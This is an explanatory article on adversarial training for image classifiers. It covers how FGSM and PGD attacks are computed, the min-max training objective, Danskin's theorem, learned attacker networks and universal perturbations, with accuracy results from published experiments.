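# Adversarial training: hardening classifiers with generated attacks

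## What is adversarial training, and what problem does it address?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters inputs so that the classifier mislabels them, and the classifier then learns to label the altered inputs correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and changes too slight for a person to notice. An input with such a change is called an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it but a person would still give it the original label. Standard training uses only unaltered examples, and it leaves even very accurate classifiers vulnerable to such attacks.

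The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed a small change to the photograph that would mislead GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change was about the size of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and Goodfellow pointed out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it was too small to alter the published files. The printed "before" and "after" pandas are therefore the same picture, and only the 32-bit numbers given to the network differed.

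An attacker can choose which wrong label a classifier gives, and that label need not resemble the right one. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows an image of a golden retriever that SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network, labels as a cabbage butterfly. The attack came from a demonstration program for the MATLAB Deep Learning Toolbox, and the only significant edit changed the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly".

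OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". Both cause a system that usually works to give a confident wrong answer, but people experience optical illusions and usually notice nothing unusual in an adversarial example. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, add that illusions rarely look like small changes to natural images, and that nobody makes them by running an optimisation against a model. They did find some effect on people who saw more heavily altered images for less than a tenth of a second. Goodfellow concluded from the difference between illusions and adversarial examples that if people can still label the altered image correctly, it still contains the information needed for the right answer, and a better classifier could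 use it.

### The terms of an attack

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 57.7% gives a loss of 0.55, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

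Training uses the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes with each weight. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the slope of the loss for each colour value in the image, and change those values in the direction that raises the loss. In OpenAI's example, the attacker takes a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

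Most experiments use one of a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, also the same size, in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers use has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes. The earliest experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are easy to classify by today's standards.

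Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a gibbon. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and researchers usually measure the change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ℓ2 budget is shared across all the values. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), a budget of 0.5 would let the attacker change one value by half its full range, or all of them by about 2 steps out of 255.

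Neither norm measures visual similarity well. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but can produce a large distance in both norms. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the ℓ∞ norm and called fuller notions of visual similarity an important direction for research. A sensible budget also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full range, because the pixels there are nearly all either ink or blank paper and people can still read the digits. The budget matters for training as well as testing, because adversarial training gives the altered image the original's label. If the budget were large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the classifier would learn wrong labels.

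The budget is one part of the threat model, the stated rules for the attacker, which also cover what he knows. In a white-box attack, he has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, he doesn't have the weights, but he can send inputs to the classifier, train a substitute on the labels it returns, and attack the substitute. OpenAI notes that the resulting images very often fool the original classifier too. An attack can also work without direct access to the network's numerical input. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial examples on paper, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier.

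Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy varies with the attack, so it means very little without its threat model. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest white-box attack in their tests and about 64% against black-box attacks. Later methods have raised both figures. Even with a stated threat model, robust accuracy can overstate a classifier's robustness, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that a better search would find.

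### How researchers found the problem

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field to the early 2000s and complain of a widespread belief that it began in 2014. Dalvi and colleagues showed that slight edits to a spam message could get it past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek then developed "good word" attacks on statistical spam filters, which also changed the text of a message. Deep image classifiers were later found to fail on images with changes that people could not see.

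Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". They were testing the common assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will give the same label to every image extremely close to it. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced that label while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Finding the exact smallest change was impractical, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, run repeatedly for each image. The search succeeded for every network on every image they tried. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after each was altered imperceptibly.

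Adversarial changes are unusual in how much they reduce a classifier's accuracy for their size. On MNIST, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large made it misclassify every image.

The changes also carried over from one network to another, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and gave them to a network with layers of 100 units, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Larger random noise caused that network no errors. Some transfer occurred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. Transfer is also why black-box attacks through a substitute model work.

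The same paper contains an early form of adversarial training. The researchers kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. The comparison used unaltered digits, so it is evidence of slightly better ordinary accuracy but does not measure resistance to attack. The slow L-BFGS search made it hard to experiment much further.

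Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle a year later with a method that came from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks' irregularity was the cause. In a linear model, an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push every input in the harmful direction, and the effects accumulate. If there are n inputs, the average weight has size m, and each input moves by ε, the output shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

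In a linear model with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and weights all of size 0.1, an attacker who can change each input by up to 8/255 can shift the output by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift it by less than 0.2. This explains why noise is so harmless compared with an attack. Real networks are not linear, however, and work on the causes of their vulnerability has continued; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example.

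If a network is roughly linear near an image, an attacker can use one gradient calculation to find which way to change every pixel, then take a single step in that direction. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes so little computation that Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training, always against the current version of the network. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

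Two control networks, trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples. So the benefit came from the choice of hard examples, not merely from more varied training data. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the hardened network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it made a mistake.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network, unlike a simple linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. This is why training on attacks might work even though the weakness is so general. Standard training doesn't reward a network for finding such a function, because the loss counts only the unaltered images. Adversarial training adds this requirement to the loss, but only experiments can show whether the network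 then learns a suitable function.

### Where the attacks come from

The attacks most commonly come from the classifier's own gradients. For each batch of images, the attack algorithm uses the current weights to search for changes that cause errors, and the classifier then trains on the altered images. FGSM searches in one step and projected gradient descent (PGD) in several. These attacks are tailored to the classifier, but the algorithm must recompute them as the weights change.

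Adversarial training can also use attacks made against other, fixed models, because attacks can transfer between models. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a simple version that trains three reference classifiers beforehand, makes an FGSM example of each image against each of them, and trains the new classifier on all these examples. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) alternated between attacks on fixed models and attacks on the classifier in training. A fixed model's gradients don't change, so they can be computed once and stored, which reduces the computation per batch. On ImageNet, this method greatly improved resistance to attacks transferred from models not used in training. Compared with training on attacks against the classifier alone, it slightly lowered clean accuracy and led to more errors under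 one-step white-box attacks.

The remaining option is a learned attacker, a second network trained to output a harmful change for whatever image it receives.

### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

Training against a learned attacker resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also sets two networks against each other, but the aim of a GAN is to produce realistic data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random noise into data, such as an image of a face, and a discriminator estimates whether a given image is real or generated. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Ideally, the generated images match the real ones so well that the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half of being real.

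In adversarial training, the attacker starts from a real image with a known label and may change it only within the budget. The attack is not meant to produce realistic images, and the developers want to keep the classifier at the end. People have long confused adversarial training with generative adversarial networks (GANs), and "Generative Adversarial Nets" has a paragraph distinguishing its method from work on adversarial examples.

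Input purification and attack detection share the aim of adversarial training. Input purification cleans an image before it reaches the classifier; *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) lists denoising networks and JPEG compression among other methods. Attack detection tries to recognise altered images so that the system can reject them. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) mentions detectors that use reduced colour depth and smoothing. Goodfellow considered rejection better than a wrong label but still unsatisfactory, because a spammer, for example, gains something from every message that a filter refuses to classify.

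## How does the basic training procedure work?

Unlike input purification and attack detection, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. The goal is to find weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every image.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

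Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. The change to the image is δ, which has one number for each colour value, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, such as all those within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that x + δ must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. L is the loss, and E is the average over all the images that the classifier might receive, though in practice the average is taken over the training set.

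The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each image. It is also inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses after the weights are set and knows all of them, as in a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

The inner maximum is the highest cross-entropy loss that any permitted change to an image can cause. If it is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Computing this maximum is usually impractical for a deep network, so an attack algorithm searches for a harmful change instead. The loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum.

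### Searching for the most harmful change

FGSM makes the search in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each slope in it with +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Values with tiny slopes move as far as values with large ones, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, and leaving one unchanged would not let another move further.

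This step is the best possible one if the network is linear between x and x′, but deep networks usually are not. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network consists of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces along the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. The two ends lay in different pieces, and the line tended to cross more pieces than a line in a random direction. The slopes that FGSM measures at the original image can therefore become inaccurate partway through the step.

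PGD takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The altered image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the permitted range. For an ℓ∞ budget, it moves any value outside that range to the nearest allowed value. If a colour value is 100 out of 255 in the original and the budget is 8, it may vary between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 109 to 108. The method's name includes "descent" because the attack raises the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative.

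PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Different starting points can lead to different harmful changes, so over many passes through the training set, the classifier trains on a variety of attacks on each image.

### The training loop

The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255 each, from a random start. Training then repeats the following steps:

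1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add a random number between −8/255 and 8/255 to every colour value, and move any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to its edge.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project each altered image back to within 8/255 of its original and to valid colour values.
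5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Hold the altered images fixed, and compute the loss on them with the original labels and the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
7. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, discard the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, and the permitted range for each value is 16/255 wide, so the search can cross the whole range from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new start the next time it comes up. The attack steps account for most of the extra computation.

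Researchers have varied the loss in step 6. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on the original image and its FGSM copy equally. They wrote that they did not explore other weightings because this first guess worked well enough. The later TRADES loss combines the loss on the original image with a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack.

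### A linear example

The procedure is easy to follow with a one-layer classifier that sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and a positive score means class +1. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

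Suppose an image has 100 pixels, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the margin is 0.2. The classifier is correct, and its loss is 0.598. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction that hurts the correct answer. This lowers the margin by 0.03 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.3, to −0.1. The loss rises to 0.744, and the classifier is wrong. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the margin would fall by 30.

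FGSM finds exactly this attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25.

For a linear classifier, there is no need to search at all, because the worst-case loss has a formula:

ln(1 + e^(−(margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|))))

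The attack subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin. In the example, ε is 0.03 and the sum is 10, so the margin falls by 0.3. Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers that reach a large margin with small weights.

L1 weight decay adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss itself. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that once the margin is large enough, the loss is nearly zero and the adversarial penalty almost disappears, whereas the weight-decay penalty remains in full. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with a budget of 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with over 5% errors on its training set.

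The formula also shows that a robust classifier should use pixels with strong signals, where a pixel's signal is the amount by which its value favours the correct answer, given the sign of its weight. Suppose 10 of the 100 pixels have a signal of 0.11 and the other 90 have a signal of 0.01. The margin is 0.1 × (10 × 0.11 + 90 × 0.01) = 0.2, as before. The attack lowers every signal by 0.03, so the strong pixels keep 0.08 but the weak ones fall to −0.02 and favour the wrong answer.

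A training update changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's signal in the training image. With a learning rate of 1, one update on the original image would increase the strong pixels' weights from 0.1 to about 0.150 in size, and the weak pixels' weights to about 0.105. One update on the attacked image instead increases the strong weights to 0.142 but reduces the weak ones to 0.0895. If the attacker then recomputes the attack, the margin rises from −0.1 to −0.0475, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.744 to 0.717.

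A pixel whose signal is below ε can only lower the worst-case margin, so further updates shrink its weight towards zero. The ten strong pixels are enough to classify this image correctly under any permitted attack. The weak pixels carry information about unaltered images, but the classifier no longer uses it.

### Why the attacks must be new

Attacking every training image once and training on the stored results fails badly in the linear example, though it would take much less computation. The weak pixels have a signal of −0.02 in the stored copy, so the updates push their weights past zero to the opposite sign.

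Suppose the weak weights have completely reversed sign, and both they and the strong weights are 0.1 in size. The margin on the stored copy is now 0.26, so the problem appears solved. But the margin on the original image is only 0.02, and a new attack lowers it to −0.28, which is worse than before training. The classifier has learned to use the stored changes as a clue to the label. This cannot last when training uses new attacks, because as soon as a weight changes sign, the attack moves that pixel the other way and the next update pushes the weight back.

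Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that old attacks also become much less effective against deep networks. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on PGD examples made against a copy of the network that had gone through standard training, and 45.8% on examples made with its own gradients. It therefore had little left to learn from attacks on the standard network. This gap between old and new attacks does not appear in every setting. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM on MNIST, examples made against the original network caused 19.6% errors in the hardened one, slightly more than the 17.9% from new examples made against the hardened network itself.

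### Why the attack can stay fixed during the weight update

Step 6 of the loop treats the altered images as ordinary data, even though the most harmful alteration depends on the weights, which are about to change. Computing the correct gradient of the min-max objective would therefore seem to require knowing how the attack will change in response.

Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives conditions under which the gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed without accounting for how the attack responds to changes in the weights. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one permitted change to the input maximizes it, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. Because the attack is already at the maximum, adjusting it very slightly gains nothing to a first approximation, so only the direct effect of the weights remains.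 In practice, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains, this means solving the inner problem and then computing the weight gradient at the solution.

The linear example satisfies the conditions as long as no weight is zero. The best attack depends only on the signs of the weights, and a small enough update doesn't change any of them, so the attack stays the same. If a weight is zero, the attacker can move that pixel either way with equal effect. Two attacks then produce the same maximum loss, and the worst-case loss has a kink at that point instead of a single slope.

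Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make training account for the attacker's response. This is impossible with FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They therefore used attacks that vary smoothly with the weights, such as adding a scaled gradient or rotating the input by a small angle. These attacks improved the network's ordinary accuracy much less than FGSM did, perhaps because the examples were easier.

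Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. ReLU units make the loss change slope abruptly at some weight settings. Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land exactly on one of those settings, so this probably matters little. More seriously, PGD may stop at a local maximum, a change that is worse for the classifier than all nearby changes but not the worst in S. Mądry and colleagues replied that the theorem still applies to a weaker attacker who can choose only from the region around that change. The update then makes progress against the adversarial example the search found, though not necessarily against the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search falls far short of the maximum, but notes that people generally stop the search early anyway.

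Even if the search finds one of the most harmful changes, updating the model against it can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that such an update lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the loss rises however small the learning rate.

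Training against one attack can raise the loss under another, as an example with two weights, u and v, shows. Suppose the loss is 1 + 2u + v under one change to an image and 1 − u + v under another. Both weights start at zero, so both losses are 1. An update against the first change, with a learning rate of 0.1, sets u to −0.2 and v to −0.1. The loss under that change falls to 0.5, but the loss under the second rises to 1.1, so the attacker will now use the second. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. The next update, against the second change, brings the losses to 0.6 and 0.9, so in this case training still reduces both, though less directly.

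Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement that accounts for several harmful changes at once. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it uses a finite set of adversarial examples to approximate the direction that lowers the worst-case loss most steeply. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster early in training, on networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain why.

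In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) write that assuming a unique worst attack is too strong for most real situations, and that machine-learning researchers largely ignore this problem because their software computes a gradient anyway. The case for holding the attack fixed in deep networks is therefore mainly experimental.

### The experiments of 2017

Much of that experimental evidence began with Mądry and colleagues, who asked whether a gradient search could find good solutions to the inner problem, and whether training on those solutions would make a network resist other attacks too.

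To study how PGD searches for harmful changes to an image, researchers ran it on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from as many as 100,000 random starting points per image. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and its final values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The changes PGD found for an image, however, were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. PGD evidently found many separate peaks in the loss, all of similar height. These peaks were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on networks with standard training.

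Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much worse changes than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the loss might have isolated higher peaks. Later evidence shows that a single search misses some adversarial examples. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with a refined version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. The classifier still labeled 70.28% of the test images correctly. That figure fell to 67.29% under a set of searches that used a different loss and each aimed at a particular wrong label, though these took about seven times as long. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the difference was more than five percentage points. Similar results from many random starts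 are therefore good evidence that more starts would add little, but weaker evidence that the search has found the worst change.

The size of the network matters a great deal in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues illustrated the reason with points on a plane. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point becomes a square that must lie entirely on one side of the boundary, the boundary may have to bend around the squares. On MNIST, they began with a network whose two convolutional layers had only 2 and 4 filters, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits with standard training, but when trained against PGD, these networks gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.7%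 to 45.8%.

The choice of training attack made a larger difference. For the wide CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples (7 steps of 2/255) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

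The network trained on FGSM examples did better on images attacked with FGSM than on unaltered ones, but it had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues concluded that FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can overfit to them, much as the linear classifier did with its stored copies. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so it is a reasonable attack to train against. Of the three networks, only the one trained on PGD examples kept a useful accuracy under all the attacks, though Mądry and colleagues still called its robustness "far from satisfactory".

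Results were much better on MNIST, where the budget was 0.3 and the training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. A network with standard training correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits and 6.4% of FGSM examples. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 93.2% of the examples from a 40-step PGD attack with one start. Its accuracy was 89.3% against the strongest attack in the tests, which used 100 steps and 20 starts.

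The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to examine its weights. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. Together with the ReLU units, these filters acted as thresholds that ignored any pixel below a certain brightness, so changing a dark pixel within the attack budget did not affect the rest of the network. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

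## Can a second network be trained to produce the attacks?

PGD searches from scratch for every image. If the harmful changes to different images share features, a second network could learn those features and then produce a change for any image in a single pass. Since 2017, researchers have trained several such attacker networks together with the classifiers they attack. The hardened classifiers resist attacks much better than classifiers with standard training, and some label unaltered images more accurately than PGD-trained ones. It is less certain that they are as robust as PGD-trained classifiers, because most tests used only a few gradient attacks.

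### The game between the two networks

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, state the objective in a simple form:

min over θ, max over φ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + ε · g(x), y) ]

The attacker network g, whose weights are φ, takes the image x and outputs one number for each colour value. Its last layer applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying the output by ε always gives a change within the budget. If the budget is 8 steps out of 255, an output of −0.5 lowers a colour value by 4 steps. Training the classifier lowers the whole expression, and training the attacker raises it. The number λ is the weight of the loss on altered images, and Wang and Yu set it to 1.

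Both networks started from random weights. On CIFAR-10, training repeated the following steps:

1. Take a batch of images and their labels, run the attacker network on each image, and add the scaled output to the image.
2. Hold the classifier fixed, and compute how its loss on the altered images changes with each of the attacker's weights. This calculation runs backwards through the classifier to the altered image, and then through the attacker.
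3. Adjust the attacker's weights in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Repeat these steps on the same batch until the attacker has had five updates.
5. Hold the attacker fixed, and adjust the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the original and altered images.
6. Go on to the next batch, keeping the weights of both networks.

Instead of the image, the attacker can take a list of random numbers, so that each draw gives a different pattern, or the correct label, so that each class has its own pattern. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares an attacker that receives only the image with one that also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss. A third design applies the gradient attacker twice, recomputing the gradient in between, which imitates two steps of PGD. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training through a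 longer chain would take too much computation.

### What one network cannot do

A learned attacker faces a limit that a separate search for each image does not:

max over g of E[ L(θ, x + ε · g(x), y) ] ≤ E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The left side is the highest average loss that any single attacker network can cause. The right side is the average worst-case loss from the min-max objective. Any change g outputs for an image is permitted, so the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum for that image, and the average loss cannot exceed the average of those maximums. The two sides are equal only if one network can produce a worst-case change for every image.

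Training a classifier against an attack network g lowers its average loss on g's attacks, but its average loss on the worst allowed changes may remain high. If g misses a whole kind of harmful change, the classifier gets no training against it. The loss from g's attacks can't exceed the worst-case loss, but neither can the loss from PGD's attacks, so this limit alone doesn't prove that PGD is the stronger attack. However, PGD can choose 3,072 new numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, using gradients computed on that image, while g must produce all its changes from one set of weights.

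How much an attacker can raise the loss also depends on its input, as the linear classifier from the previous section shows. Suppose there are equally many images of both classes, and every image has a margin of 0.2, as in that example. The worst change again raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.744. Its direction depends only on the label, so an attacker that receives the label can reach 0.744 on every image with two patterns, one for each class. An attacker that receives only random numbers cannot match its pattern to the class. A pattern that lowers the margin of one class by 0.3 raises that of the other by 0.3, which gives losses of 0.744 and 0.474. The average is 0.609, only slightly above the 0.598 without an attack.

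In general, an attacker that receives only random numbers cannot cause a higher average loss than the best single pattern added to every image. Each of its outputs is such a pattern, and the average loss over several patterns cannot exceed the loss from the best one.

Deep networks with standard training are vulnerable even to this restricted attack. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn ten random numbers into a pattern that changes no colour value in an ImageNet picture by more than 10 steps out of 255. Depending on the classifier, the patterns changed the predicted label of 78% to 96% of the test images. The training rewarded variety as well as success, because earlier methods kept finding nearly the same pattern. The classifiers stayed fixed, so this was only an attack, though Mopuri and colleagues suggested using the patterns for adversarial training.

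Wang and Yu compared attackers with different inputs on a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier trained in the standard way. Its accuracy was 91.6% on unaltered images. It fell to 45.3% under an attacker that received random numbers, 11.2% under one that received the label and so produced one fixed pattern per class, and 6.1% under a large network that received the image. A smaller image network had too few filters and reduced accuracy only to 31.1%, so it did less harm than the ten fixed patterns. PGD reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

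These four attackers differed in strength but trained similarly robust classifiers. When Wang and Yu trained a new classifier against each attacker, its accuracy under PGD was between 33.4% and 37.7%, with the highest figure coming from the attacker that received the label. They found the similarity surprising and suggested that the attackers' similar output layers might explain it. An attacker's success against a fixed, undefended classifier is evidently a poor predictor of its value in training, where it must keep finding errors as the classifier changes.

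### One pattern for every image

The inequality is easiest to see when the attacker is a single pattern. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) used no attacker network and trained classifiers against one change δ, added to every image. For each batch, they updated the classifier's weights once, averaged the gradient of the loss over the batch, moved every value of δ by ε in the direction that raised the loss, and projected δ back into the budget. The pattern carried over to the next batch, so it kept improving without an inner search.

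They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. The universal attack computed one pattern for all the images, and PGD took 20 steps on each image separately:

| Training | Unaltered images | Universal attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| On a universal pattern | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

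The classifier trained on a universal pattern lost less than two percentage points of accuracy under the attack it had trained for, but it misclassified most of the test set when the attack searched for a separate change to each image. PGD training protected well against both attacks, as expected, because the changes PGD can choose for each image include universal patterns. The PGD-trained classifier was less accurate than the other under the universal attack almost entirely because it was less accurate on clean images.

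The 17.2% is still much better than the complete failure of FGSM training, which requires about the same computation. But that accuracy depended on how the pattern was updated. When Shafahi and colleagues used the Adam optimiser instead of the sign of the gradient, accuracy under PGD was only 2.6%, although accuracy under the universal attack was almost unchanged at 91.6%.

Universal training takes about twice as long as standard training. Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra time by computing the gradients for the weights and the pattern in the same backward pass. On CIFAR-10, this faster version lowered accuracy under the universal attack from 91.8% to 86.1%. On ImageNet, where they allowed changes of up to 10 steps out of 255, AlexNet's accuracy under the universal attack was 3.9% after standard training, 42.0% after universal training, and 28.3% after the faster version.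 Its accuracy on clean images fell from 56.4% to 49.5% with universal training and to 48.4% with the faster version. At the time, no ImageNet classifier could resist changes of that size made separately for each image, so a defence against universal patterns was a more attainable goal.

### Computation and stability

A ten-step PGD attack passes each batch forwards and backwards through the classifier ten times. An attacker network that receives only the image produces its changes in one forward pass. This saving in computation is the main argument for a learned attacker, but the attacker needs training, and every update to its weights requires a forward and a backward pass through both networks.

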